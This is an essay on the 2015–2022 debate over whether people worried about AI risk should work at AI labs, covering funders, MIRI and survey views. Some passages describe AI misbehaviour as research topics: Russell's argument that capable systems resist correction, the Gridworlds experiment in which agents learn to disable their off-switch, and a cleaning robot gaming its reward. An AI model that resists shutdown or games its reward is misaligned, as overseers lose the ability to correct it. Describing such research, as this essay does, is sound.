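# Should AI safety researchers work inside the companies building advanced AI? The debate of 2015–2022

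## The labs, the safety teams and the choice people faced

Between 2015 and 2022, people who believed that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagreed about whether to take jobs at the companies building it. The main employers were DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's in-house AI research group. All three worked mostly on making AI systems more capable, but they also had researchers working to make those systems safe. Many of the people weighing an offer came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good.

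Almost all participants in the debate feared that advanced AI might kill everyone. Someone who thought this was science fiction could decide whether to take a lab job on the usual grounds, such as pay and colleagues. The choice was harder for people who shared the fear and had the skills to work on the technology.

### Why anyone expected a catastrophe

The worry was about systems that nobody had built yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An early overview, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, treated it as plausible that people would build something like this in this century. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, deals with a more capable intelligence, one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains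 of interest", according to the definition quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*.

Some people expected advanced AI soon. Dewey oversaw AI grants at the funder Open Philanthropy. In a talk about those grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), he gave a better than 10% chance that by 2036 AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution had. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%, and he told TIME in 2023 that he had not changed his mind.

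Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that a very capable machine could be dangerous because of its ability to make good decisions, whether or not it is conscious. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces his argument. A system makes good decisions relative to an objective that people have to supply, and human values are so hard to write down that the objective will probably be a little wrong. Any sufficiently capable system will also tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with nearly any goal. The result is a competent machine that pursues the wrong objective and resists correction.

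In *Should AI Be Open?*, a December 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander used Google Maps to explain the resistance to correction. Google Maps occasionally tells someone to drive off a cliff, and Google quietly patches the program. A system more capable than its programmers might not accept the patch. Testing an early, weak version helps only if the system still behaves well once it reaches superhuman ability. Alexander thought it could reach that level very fast (a "hard takeoff"), which would leave little time to find out whether it did.

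He also pointed to competition. If one developer will test for as long as it takes and another only wants to finish first, the careless one is faster and wins any fair contest. People in the debate called this a race, in which each lab takes less care or time for fear that another will get there first. Dewey made the same point in terms of budgets, since money and time spent on making a system safer are not spent on racing.

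People differed widely in how worried they were about advanced AI. Dewey had met AI researchers who thought that getting systems to do what their operators intend would be solved in the course of making them useful, and others who thought work on the problem was already overdue. Most fell somewhere in between. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity". They preferred to discuss accidents with existing techniques because they found that talk of superintelligence often became speculative and imprecise. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. Someone who shares their view of the odds can accept a job at a lab more easily than someone who expects extinction by default, and this difference explains a good part of the later quarrel.

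### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that much of OpenAI's research was about "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities", and cited the systems it had trained to beat human champions at Dota 2, a complicated strategy video game.

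Safety research is work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether or not it also makes them more useful. Alignment is the part of this research that tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, it can disable its vision and collect the reward without cleaning.

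DeepMind researchers turned several such problems into small experiments. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of worlds on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions and learns from reward) moves one square at a time. In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step. The direct route passes through a square that, half the time, freezes the agent until the episode ends at step 100. This represents a human operator switching the agent off. A button slightly out of the way disables the off-switch.

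The agent scores higher on average if it takes the detour to press the button. On the direct route it gets slightly under 50 points half the time and loses 100 the other half, for an average below −25. The detour takes a few extra steps but earns the 50 every time. An agent that learns the task well therefore learns to disable its off switch, without malice or any instruction to do so. Leike and colleagues kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counted only the episodes without an interruption, in which the detour just wastes steps. They then trained two algorithms that were current at the time, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole set of worlds. Both became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score wherever the two differed. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm could guess what the designers had left out of the visible reward.

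Some work is both safety and capabilities research. In 2017 the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's behaviour and the system learns from the ratings. RLHF serves alignment, but it also makes systems more useful. Cases like this made it hard to decide whether a particular job was a "safety job".

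### The organisations

A capabilities lab, or simply a lab, is an organisation whose main research output advances AI capabilities, even if it also has a safety team. The ones that matter here appeared in this order:

- 2010: Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London with the aim of building AGI and using it to solve humanity's other problems.
- January 2014: Google bought DeepMind. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gives the reported price as $400 million to $500 million. Google was also setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*.
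- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2015) announced $1 billion in commitments from its funders and promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".
- March 2019: OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could now earn a return, up to a fixed multiple of what they put in.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, a new lab with safety as its stated purpose, and one more competitor in what its critics regarded as a race.
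- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew a million users within days, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The period ends with ChatGPT because its release drew wider attention to the question of whether to work at OpenAI, which had previously interested a few thousand people at most. DeepMind and Google Brain count as separate employers under one owner during this period because they did not merge into Google DeepMind until April 2023.

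The labs were open with recruits about the danger. Legg, who led DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI, regularly used job interviews to discuss how soon AGI might come and what risks it posed. He did this partly to see how applicants reacted, since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became the company's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future, though she still took the job.

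OpenAI's founders had talked about the danger too. Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the founding statement acknowledged that human-level AI could damage society as much as help it. One sentence of that statement exists in two versions. In the version on OpenAI's website, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The version that Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch ends with "as is possible safely". Alexander's quotation from the same month, like the website's version, lacks "safely", so it is hard to tell when the wording changed or in which direction.

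### The people outside

The oldest participant was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. It worked on the mathematics of building AI that would reliably pursue the goals people gave it. Several of the most pessimistic people in the debate worked at MIRI or were close to it.

Open Philanthropy supplied much of the money, and it backed university research, the labs' leading critics and a lab at the same time. Dewey's strategy for it was to build a field of researchers, on the theory that the world would fare better if capable people had already spent years on the problem when transformative AI arrived. By 2017 it had made large grants to academics, including Russell's group at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, and it had funded MIRI in 2016. It had also entered a partnership with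 OpenAI, which Dewey described as an active collaboration that went beyond funding.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advised people on how to do good with their careers, steered many of them towards AI. Its survey *Anonymous advice* is one of the best records of how informed people disagreed. The organisation asked 22 people, chosen for their knowledge and range of views, whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, before GPT-4 was released. Readers can't check which of them had an employer to defend, but anonymity presumably made them franker. The organisation published its full review of lab jobs later, in June 2023, and revised it in May 2024 to express more concern (Koehler 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*).

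Much of the rest of the debate took place in public on three connected websites: LessWrong, a discussion site that formed around Yudkowsky's writing; the AI Alignment Forum, for technical researchers; and the Effective Altruism Forum. Both lab employees and their critics posted there.

### The jobs in dispute

"Working at a lab" covered at least three kinds of job, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

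Safety research, such as the work Leike and colleagues did at DeepMind, was the least contested kind of job at a lab. The worry was that it might do harm indirectly, by making products more useful and so speeding up AI development, or by making the employer look more careful than it was.

The second kind was capabilities research done either to learn machine learning from the people best at it or to rise to a position of influence. Any harm comes from the work itself, before any benefit. Much depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. One anonymous respondent to 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about a six-thousandth to overall progress. Another thought this averaging was wrong because a few top researchers and engineers account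 for a large share of all progress. Both can be right, since the average fits a new graduate but not someone the labs are competing to hire.

The third kind of job covered policy, communications, operations, security and fundraising. Clark held one when he testified to Congress as OpenAI's strategy and communications director. People in these roles don't write training code, but they can affect the pace of AI a good deal, for instance by attracting investment or persuading governments to pay attention to safety.

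### Four positions and four questions

On what to do, people took roughly four positions.

- Join: take a job at a lab, because its decisions will be safer with worried people in the room.
- Refuse: stay away from organisations that are hastening AGI, because no good an employee does there is likely to make up for it.
- Work outside: do safety research or policy work at a university, a nonprofit or a government body, where it remains independent of a lab's products and payroll.
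- Decide role by role: judge the particular team, task and level of seniority, because "the labs" is too coarse a category to say yes or no to.

Many people combined lab work with independent work. One respondent to 80,000 Hours was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers splitting their time between a lab and an independent group.

The disagreement is partly about values, since some people think it is wrong to help build something dangerous even when the expected benefits outweigh the harms. But it is mostly about four questions of fact.

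1. Do safety-minded employees change what a lab does? The case for joining needs decisions that would have gone differently without them.
2. Does safety research speed up AI progress, and if so by how much compared with the safety it buys?
3. Do safety-minded people make the race between labs safer, by building trust among competitors and setting standards, or do they feed it by lending talent and respectability to one more contender?
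4. Does working at a lab change what a researcher believes and is willing to say? One respondent could easily imagine a recruit who goes in to learn, makes friends, and comes out thinking the risk overblown, without ever having met an argument for this that they would have accepted at the start.

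## The case for joining: influence from inside

Wiblin (2017) interviewed Dario Amodei for the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, when Amodei had been at OpenAI for about a year. Amodei said OpenAI generally believed that people have to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that being there also makes them better able to build safety into the final system. The first claim concerns access to advanced models, which became a separate dispute. The second is the case for joining. The argument is that someone will build the system, and people inside the company will have more say than outsiders over how carefully it is built.

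Amodei held two beliefs that make this more persuasive. He thought the field set the pace of AI and he had little control over it, so he preferred to work on things he could change, such as getting labs to cooperate. He also didn't think catastrophe was the default, and he compared his work to installing a fire alarm. He accepted that an AGI could destroy humanity if its builders handled safety badly enough, but guessed there was "maybe" a better than 50% chance that people would see how to make AGI safe as they got closer to it. If he was about right, making one lab somewhat more careful could well make the difference. It would help much less if nearly every AGI project were going to end in disaster.

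### From a job offer to a safer decision

The case for influence from inside is that safety-minded employees make a lab's decisions safer than they would otherwise be. For that to happen, five things have to go right, one after another.

1. The lab hires someone who cares about safety. If the runner-up was just as worried about AI, the lab's decisions come out the same.
2. The new employee does work that colleagues respect. Amodei said that OpenAI did not lower its machine-learning bar at all for people who wanted to work on safety.
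3. Respect turns into trust or rank. Either the people who make decisions start to ask for the employee's opinion, or the employee becomes one of them.
4. The employee shifts what colleagues regard as normal, or changes a leader's choice. Agreeing with a decision that the leader was about to make anyway doesn't count.
5. The change holds when it becomes costly, for instance because a competitor is ahead or investors want a return.

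If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds about 17% of the time. At 50% per step, it succeeds about 3% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody in the debate had measured the real ones. A small chance can still justify the attempt when the stakes are this high. But an employee who does capabilities research starts contributing to AI progress at step 2, and continues to do so whether or not the later steps succeed.

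Replaceability strengthens the case for joining. If a worried engineer turns down a job, the lab will probably hire someone less worried, who will write much the same code and raise fewer objections.

People hoped to influence the labs by persuading colleagues day to day, shaping decisions about publication and release, rising to senior posts, and being on staff when a lab built the most dangerous systems.

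### Persuading colleagues

In mid-2017 three or four of OpenAI's roughly 55 staff did technical safety work. Amodei told Wiblin that most of the others thought the issues were worth thinking about, but that many doubted anyone could do concrete work on them yet. He wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the RLHF paper partly to change their minds. Some colleagues said they now saw what safety work could be. Others said the work was just machine learning and they didn't see what it had to do with AGI. When that happened, he would try to write another paper that drew the connection.

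This kind of persuasion depends on safety research looking like good research to people who don't share the worry. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) summarized Amodei's view that the most valuable safety work also helps to solve present-day problems, and that people can do it in the same way as any other machine-learning research. Jan Leike, who worked on safety at DeepMind, similarly told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that AI and AI safety are "really the same problems" and call for the same tools. A safety researcher can therefore earn respect in the same way as everyone else at the lab. However, colleagues can accept the research as useful without accepting the reason for it.

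Expert 8, an anonymous respondent to 80,000 Hours, argued that much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their "normative and organizational influence" rather than from the work they do. In Expert 8's view, teams outside safety will have to absorb and implement the critical safety insights, so people who care about safety need to be on those teams. Expert 8 wanted people worried about safety to spread out across machine learning, including areas that look like capabilities research, and to favour the specialisms that the leading labs value most.

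This account of how organisations change is plausible but hard to check. Other people can read a safety paper and judge its quality, but influence on norms leaves much less evidence, so a researcher whose work has led nowhere can always hope to have had some. Norms also spread in both directions, and one worried person on a team of twenty may adopt the norms of the other nineteen.

Expert 10 described employees as part of an organisation's "conscience" and advised them to pay attention to what the company does, ask for the thinking behind it and speak up when they are unhappy. They should also spend at least 95% of their working time doing their own job well, because criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer. In Expert 10's view, anyone who isn't performing well should focus on improving, or leave, rather than debate company strategy.

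Expert 10 also warned against getting into a financial or psychological position that makes it hard to quit. This matters most when a safer choice would set the company back, since an employer can more easily ignore an objector who would struggle to leave.

If people in capabilities jobs follow this advice, they earn the right to criticise by doing excellent capabilities work, so those whose objections count most have also sped up AI the most. Expert 10 thought the benefits outweighed a typical engineer's small effect on the pace of AI, but this is much less obvious for a star researcher.

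### Release decisions, senior posts and the last years before AGI

Labs decide which results to publish and which models to release. Another respondent to 80,000 Hours thought that a lab can often reduce the harm from capabilities research, sometimes to nothing, by being careful about how it uses or discloses the work, though such precautions can be brittle. This makes release decisions an attractive target for employees who want to reduce harm. A handful of people make these decisions, so an employee who wants to change one doesn't have to persuade the whole company.

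Labs have strong reasons to publish. Expert 3, one of the most pessimistic respondents, expected teams that promise secrecy "when it matters" to keep publishing until it was too late, perhaps arguing that they couldn't otherwise hire the best people. An employee who argues for holding a paper back is asking colleagues to give up credit for their work.

Senior employees can help make decisions as well as argue for them, and several of the people who joined early rose to senior posts. Amodei became OpenAI's vice president of research. Leike left the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, after about six months because he had come to think that experiments were more valuable than theory and that DeepMind was a better place to do them. DeepMind's technical safety team was so small when he applied that all three of the company's founders interviewed him. From 2021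 he was head of alignment at OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours.

Amodei's career shows the drawback of this route as well as its promise. At OpenAI he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), which were among the lab's most important capabilities results. Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey pointed out that faster AI progress leaves people worried about AI less time to reach positions of influence. Someone who rises by speeding up AI progress therefore shortens that time.

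Paul Christiano, Amodei's colleague on the safety team, had a narrower aim. He wrote in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that he had spent a lot of time at OpenAI largely because he wanted to help get applied alignment work going there. By then he had left, but the team still existed under Leike and OpenAI had other, similar efforts, so the change outlasted his time at the company. However, a company can keep an alignment team without delaying any product, so the team's survival is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when safety and the product conflicted.

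The last route is to be at the lab shortly before AGI is built. Amodei told Wiblin that some of the hardest safety problems may be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before then. In that case, slowing development only postpones those years, and what matters is who is at the lab when they come. He wanted to stay at OpenAI doing safety research until somebody built AGI. Less than four years later, he and others had left to found Anthropic. He could still pursue his plan because he now ran a lab himself, but most employees who fall out with their leaders can't do that. They have to pick the right lab years in advance and then manage to stay.

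### Open Philanthropy's board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy tried to gain influence over OpenAI without taking jobs there. It recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee the lab's safety and governance work. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's (2017) explanation of the grant is the fullest written statement of the theory of inside influence from the period. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", more than on anything the money would pay for.

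Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fit this description. It expected such companies to be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, making their subject respectable, and shaping policy discussions if transformative AI looked close.

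Open Philanthropy's argument about timing mattered more. It argued that work on AI risk matters most if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that work only on reducing risk. Because it thought nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, it preferred a position from which it could react to many situations over a bet on any particular line of research. It described itself as willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact.

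Karnofsky's board seat let him skip most of the chain, since it gave him rank without years of respected work. His plans for the seat were modest. He expected to visit about once a week and to speak up for alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. OpenAI's leaders seem unlikely to have objected to any of this in 2017.

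When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought that labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By the time of the grant, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, but it expected that new ones might arise. It hoped to discuss them productively and did not explain how Karnofsky would prevail if discussion failed.

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant by whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in what OpenAI did "and/or changes in our thinking". The grant could therefore pass even if it changed only the funder's thinking. The test for renewal after three years was tougher. Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether the funder's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

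Open Philanthropy also disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI's staff. Amodei and Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI was one of the two labs worth getting close to, and at least two of them already worked there. The judgement may still have been right, since most people in AI at the time would have put OpenAI and DeepMind near the top of the list. Friendship also builds the trust that inside influence depends on, but it makes it more painful to conclude after three years that the lab is doing harm.

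One early critic thought the influence would flow the other way. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something other than money, most obviously an endorsement as a safety project from the field's main funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That October, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI one eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

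The premise that the money mattered little to OpenAI is doubtful. The grant came to only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced in 2015, but when Wiblin asked who was funding the lab, Amodei named three main donors. One was Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The point about endorsement still holds, because OpenAI got the endorsement on the day the grant was announced, while Open Philanthropy got only a chance to influence later decisions.

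### Why the argument weakens for junior recruits

Karnofsky's position was far more senior than a graduate's first job. Expert 4 told 80,000 Hours that people should take a capabilities role to lobby for work on AI risk if the role is very senior, but not if it is junior.

A good junior engineer can get hired and do respected work. Daniel Ziegler left a Stanford PhD, prepared for six weeks and got a job on OpenAI's safety team, as well as an offer from MIRI. Four months into the job, he told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?* that his role was to prototype the team's researchers' ideas for training aligned systems and find out what worked. This is useful safety research, but it only gives him influence over prototypes, while other people decide what OpenAI trains or releases.

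For a junior recruit, the weak steps are therefore the middle ones, turning respect into rank and using rank to change a decision. A senior recruit already has rank, has probably met the leaders they hope to influence, and can sometimes negotiate terms before signing. A junior recruit has a chance of promotion some years away, in competition with colleagues who may be less worried about AI and have no reason to risk their standing by objecting. By the time the promotion comes, the lab's investors and the recruit's own opinions may have changed.

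The usual defense of junior capabilities work is that one more engineer hardly changes the pace of AI, because there are so many others. The same reasoning suggests that one more engineer hardly changes the company's decisions. Anyone who claims that a junior recruit has a negligible effect on what the lab builds but a significant effect on what it decides has to explain the difference. The best explanation is probably that employees can act together, since leaders can ignore one unhappy engineer much more easily than fifty. A recruit then has some influence as part of a group, but it depends on the others acting too.

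The careers of Amodei and Leike are a poor guide to how much influence a typical safety researcher would have inside a lab. Both joined when the safety teams were tiny and the founders were easy to reach. They are also well known because they rose, and public accounts tend to leave out the worried engineers who joined a lab and changed nothing.

Seniority increases the harm a person can do as well as the good. Expert 1 said that some jobs, usually senior ones, are likely to be harmful unless the person really believes in the lab. They gave fundraising and publicity that hypes the lab's capabilities as examples.

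More recent testimony from inside a lab is more encouraging for junior people on safety teams. In December 2025 Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that the companies' own safety teams probably contribute more than anyone else to the technical measures that make AI systems safer. His team had plenty of ideas but too few people to implement them. A model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, such as speed and the ability to speak several languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with others. The company does care, he thought, but it can take on only a few safety changes at a time, so outsiders would do best to treat it as apathetic. Under those conditions, an engineer who can add an obvious safety measure to the product without breaking anything else is valuable even without a say in strategy.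 This is a reason to join a safety team, but not to join a capabilities team in the hope of being listened to later.

For such an engineer, the better argument for joining is the training. Expert 1 thought that the skills a junior person gains at a lab probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities does harm. Leike had similarly advised in 2018 that people worried too much about doing capabilities research early on and should concentrate on their career capital. This argument holds even if the recruit never changes a decision at the lab, provided they eventually move into safety work.

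## The case for refusing: MIRI and other critics

The training argument depends on the assumption that a junior engineer does little harm while learning. Some of the people most afraid of AI, including several at MIRI, disagreed and thought almost anyone who shared their fear should turn down jobs at the labs. They took years to reach this position, and MIRI had congratulated OpenAI when it launched.

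### MIRI's welcome to OpenAI

MIRI published *OpenAI and other news* on the day OpenAI launched in 2015. In it, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called OpenAI the biggest news of the month. He had talked with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman while they put the team together and looked forward to working with them. He was optimistic that OpenAI would produce "promising new AI alignment research in addition to AI capabilities research".

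MIRI struck that sentence out in November 2021. In a note under the post, Soares recalled that he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" but had expressed only the optimism. He also worried that readers might think he had been hoping for a lot of capabilities research. He had meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation that might also do a good amount of alignment research.

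A recollection from six years later is weak evidence of what Soares felt in 2015. If it is accurate, though, he kept most of his doubts to himself when OpenAI was new and its founders were talking to him.

In his launch-day post, Soares quoted OpenAI's founding statement with the same ending as Conn, "as is possible safely". The word "safely" was therefore probably in the original, and OpenAI removed it soon afterwards.

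### Hoffman's dilemma

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI provoked a much harsher judgement from Ben Hoffman, who also criticised the price of the board seat, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (April 2017). By his account, Musk had hoped that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge from a hostile AI, until Demis Hassabis of DeepMind pointed out that the AI would follow people there. Musk then helped to start OpenAI with good intentions, but Hoffman thought it made the danger worse. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

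Some critics argued that OpenAI's founding could lead to a race with DeepMind. In their view, DeepMind's lead had been large enough for it to stop and check its work, but now it had a close competitor. If one team hurried, the other would notice and, trusting itself more than its rival, release a system it believed was probably safe. OpenAI also planned to publish its results, which would help other competitors who might care less about safety than either of them.

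Hoffman thought it more likely that the research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and recruits away from groups that worked directly on the problem, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The grant also took up time that Holden Karnofsky could have given to others. Newcomers persuaded by the case for AI safety would look for somewhere to work and first find an organisation that mostly did capabilities research.

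In this second case the research itself is harmless. Hoffman even thought publishing it would be a great gift to the public, since it would make the world richer and spread the gains widely. He objected to OpenAI and its funders presenting ordinary AI research as a way to make superintelligence safe.

Both halves of the dilemma rest on assumptions that Hoffman did not prove. The first half holds only if DeepMind would have used its lead to be careful and the lead would have lasted. If Facebook or some other company would have caught up within a few years anyway, OpenAI only made the race start sooner. The second half holds only if the supply of money and talent was roughly fixed, but OpenAI's fame may have introduced people to AI safety who later worked at MIRI or somewhere like it. Hoffman expected that he might change his mind a lot after publishing.

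Hoffman's argument that founding and funding OpenAI had been a mistake also does not settle whether a safety researcher should work there, since the lab would exist even if the researcher declined the job. His friend and former housemate Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, and Hoffman did not criticise him for it. He called Christiano one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety he knew. Hoffman thought that the lab's capabilities research was good and that its safety research was sincere, but he couldn't see why the two belonged in the same organisation. Many people he had asked tried to make the best possible case for OpenAI, but none of them would defend it as their own opinion.

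The dilemma is more awkward for someone considering capabilities work for the sake of safety. If the research matters, they are speeding up the race to build advanced AI, and if it doesn't, they could do more good elsewhere.

One reader who replied to Hoffman had worked at a machine-learning startup where the staff took superintelligence seriously as a distant problem. Their models struggled with basic language tasks, and nobody there could imagine how fixing that would suddenly produce a general intelligence. In 2017 this was a sensible reason to favour the second half of the dilemma. The labs' later progress came largely from making language models bigger, and the first half, which Hoffman thought less likely, is now the one that matters.

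### MIRI stops publishing

Hoffman had objected to OpenAI's openness as well as its existence. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its own research secret, a policy Nate Soares (2018) called "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

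MIRI sought what Soares called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Students today can understand infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. MIRI wanted to do the same for ideas such as optimisation and aiming a system at a goal. Soares worried that developers could reach AGI without these concepts, by trial and error, as evolution produced humans. People pursue many things that evolution did not select them to pursue, and an AI built by trial and error might likewise end up with goals nobody intended.

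Soares could not tell whether a better understanding of alignment would also speed up AI, and he explained why with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic uses an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It does not make computers faster, so anyone who invents something like it can safely publish it. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can. If MIRI's results turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them might do harm, and it could take many years to find out, so Soares preferred to wait before publishing.

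Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas when they had not yet considered how those ideas might affect AI capabilities. They reported that their brainstorming went further at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. These are impressions from people who favoured the policy, and Soares gave no measurements.

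He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get outside criticism and raise money, and to prevent researchers elsewhere from building on its results. Recruits would also have to take more on trust. An engineer choosing between MIRI and OpenAI, as Daniel Ziegler had, could read OpenAI's papers and judge their quality, but could no longer do this with MIRI's newest work.

MIRI had mostly needed a rare kind of mathematician, but Soares wrote that its new projects could use excellent programmers from many backgrounds, so it was now competing with the labs for some of the same people. He did not tell them that lab jobs were wrong. In a footnote he praised Christiano, who was still at OpenAI, as a "top-tier researcher" making a direct attempt on the core problems of alignment. So in 2018 MIRI's leader still thought that an employee of a capabilities lab could do some of the best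 work in the field.

### Yudkowsky on the time that remains

Eliezer Yudkowsky was gloomier by September 2021, when he answered questions from anonymous guests in an online chat. He said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. An edited transcript appeared as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021).

Much of his complaint about the labs concerned publication. He regarded the time left before AGI as a common resource, which researchers use up the way fishermen empty a shared sea. A researcher who publishes gains status and a higher salary, while everyone loses a little time. Both the loss and the researcher's prestige grow with each step from an internal result to a public demonstration, a paper explaining the method, the code, and finally the trained model.

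He wanted the labs to change these incentives. DeepMind, for example, could let researchers keep a discovery secret and still get credit for it when they came up for promotion. He said he might be "super interested" in working with DeepMind researchers himself if the company set up a closed group that shared its results with no one outside it, except perhaps Hassabis. He would also have considered a project with five particular people at Anthropic if it were separate from the rest of the company, though he wasn't sure that Anthropic had the time or the interest. He was more wary of OpenAI. He regarded developing AI openly as close to the worst possible strategy, and he believed that many of the people who understood this had left the company. He said he would reconsider if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in its original mission.

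Yudkowsky therefore objected to open publication and careless organisations, but not to every lab job. His objection also did not match the usual division between safety and capabilities work. A capabilities researcher in a closed group at DeepMind could be more acceptable to him than a safety researcher who published a method for making models more useful.

He wanted secrecy to start early so that the first lab to build AGI would have a longer lead. He expected that DeepMind would probably be first and that somebody else would follow within about a year. If that was Anthropic, it might also refrain from running the system at a dangerous level. Two years later the technology would start to reach Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies that stole code from one another, and one of them would run it at a dangerous level. A lab that stopped publishing only when AGI was obviously close would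 already have given away nearly all the earlier steps, so a competitor might need just three more months to catch up. He did not think secrecy would solve alignment, but anyone who found a solution would need time to put it into practice.

Outsiders can't check what a closed group is doing, and neither can most of the company's own staff. Expert 10 in the 80,000 Hours survey wanted employees to watch what their employer did and object when they were unhappy. They can't object to work they don't know about, so the secrecy Yudkowsky wanted would weaken the influence of employees outside the group, and the outcome would depend more heavily on having picked the right people for it.

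Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, reminded Yudkowsky that gloom about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, and Yudkowsky then warned against too much of it in a preface to the transcript. He wrote that people who would rather cooperate than destroy the world shouldn't be "too picky" or rule out teaming up with Hassabis or whoever else was in front.

### Experts 3 and 5

Two of the anonymous respondents to 80,000 Hours also cared a great deal about secrecy, but they were stricter about jobs. Expert 5 thought that nobody had a plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, and compared the labs to companies pulling an asteroid towards the Earth, hoping to make money from it. Under those conditions, Expert 5 thought it unacceptable to publish capabilities results, release models, draw attention to the techniques behind secret results, or make AI look so exciting or profitable that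 more people would start companies.

Expert 5 advised people to find a company that neither pushes the frontier nor releases its code, rather than leave AI altogether. Ideally, the company would state clearly that its research will always be closed. Expert 5 also suggested avoiding colleagues who would be sad to miss out on prestigious papers. This advice rules out any lab that is trying to build the most capable models, however carefully it behaves otherwise.

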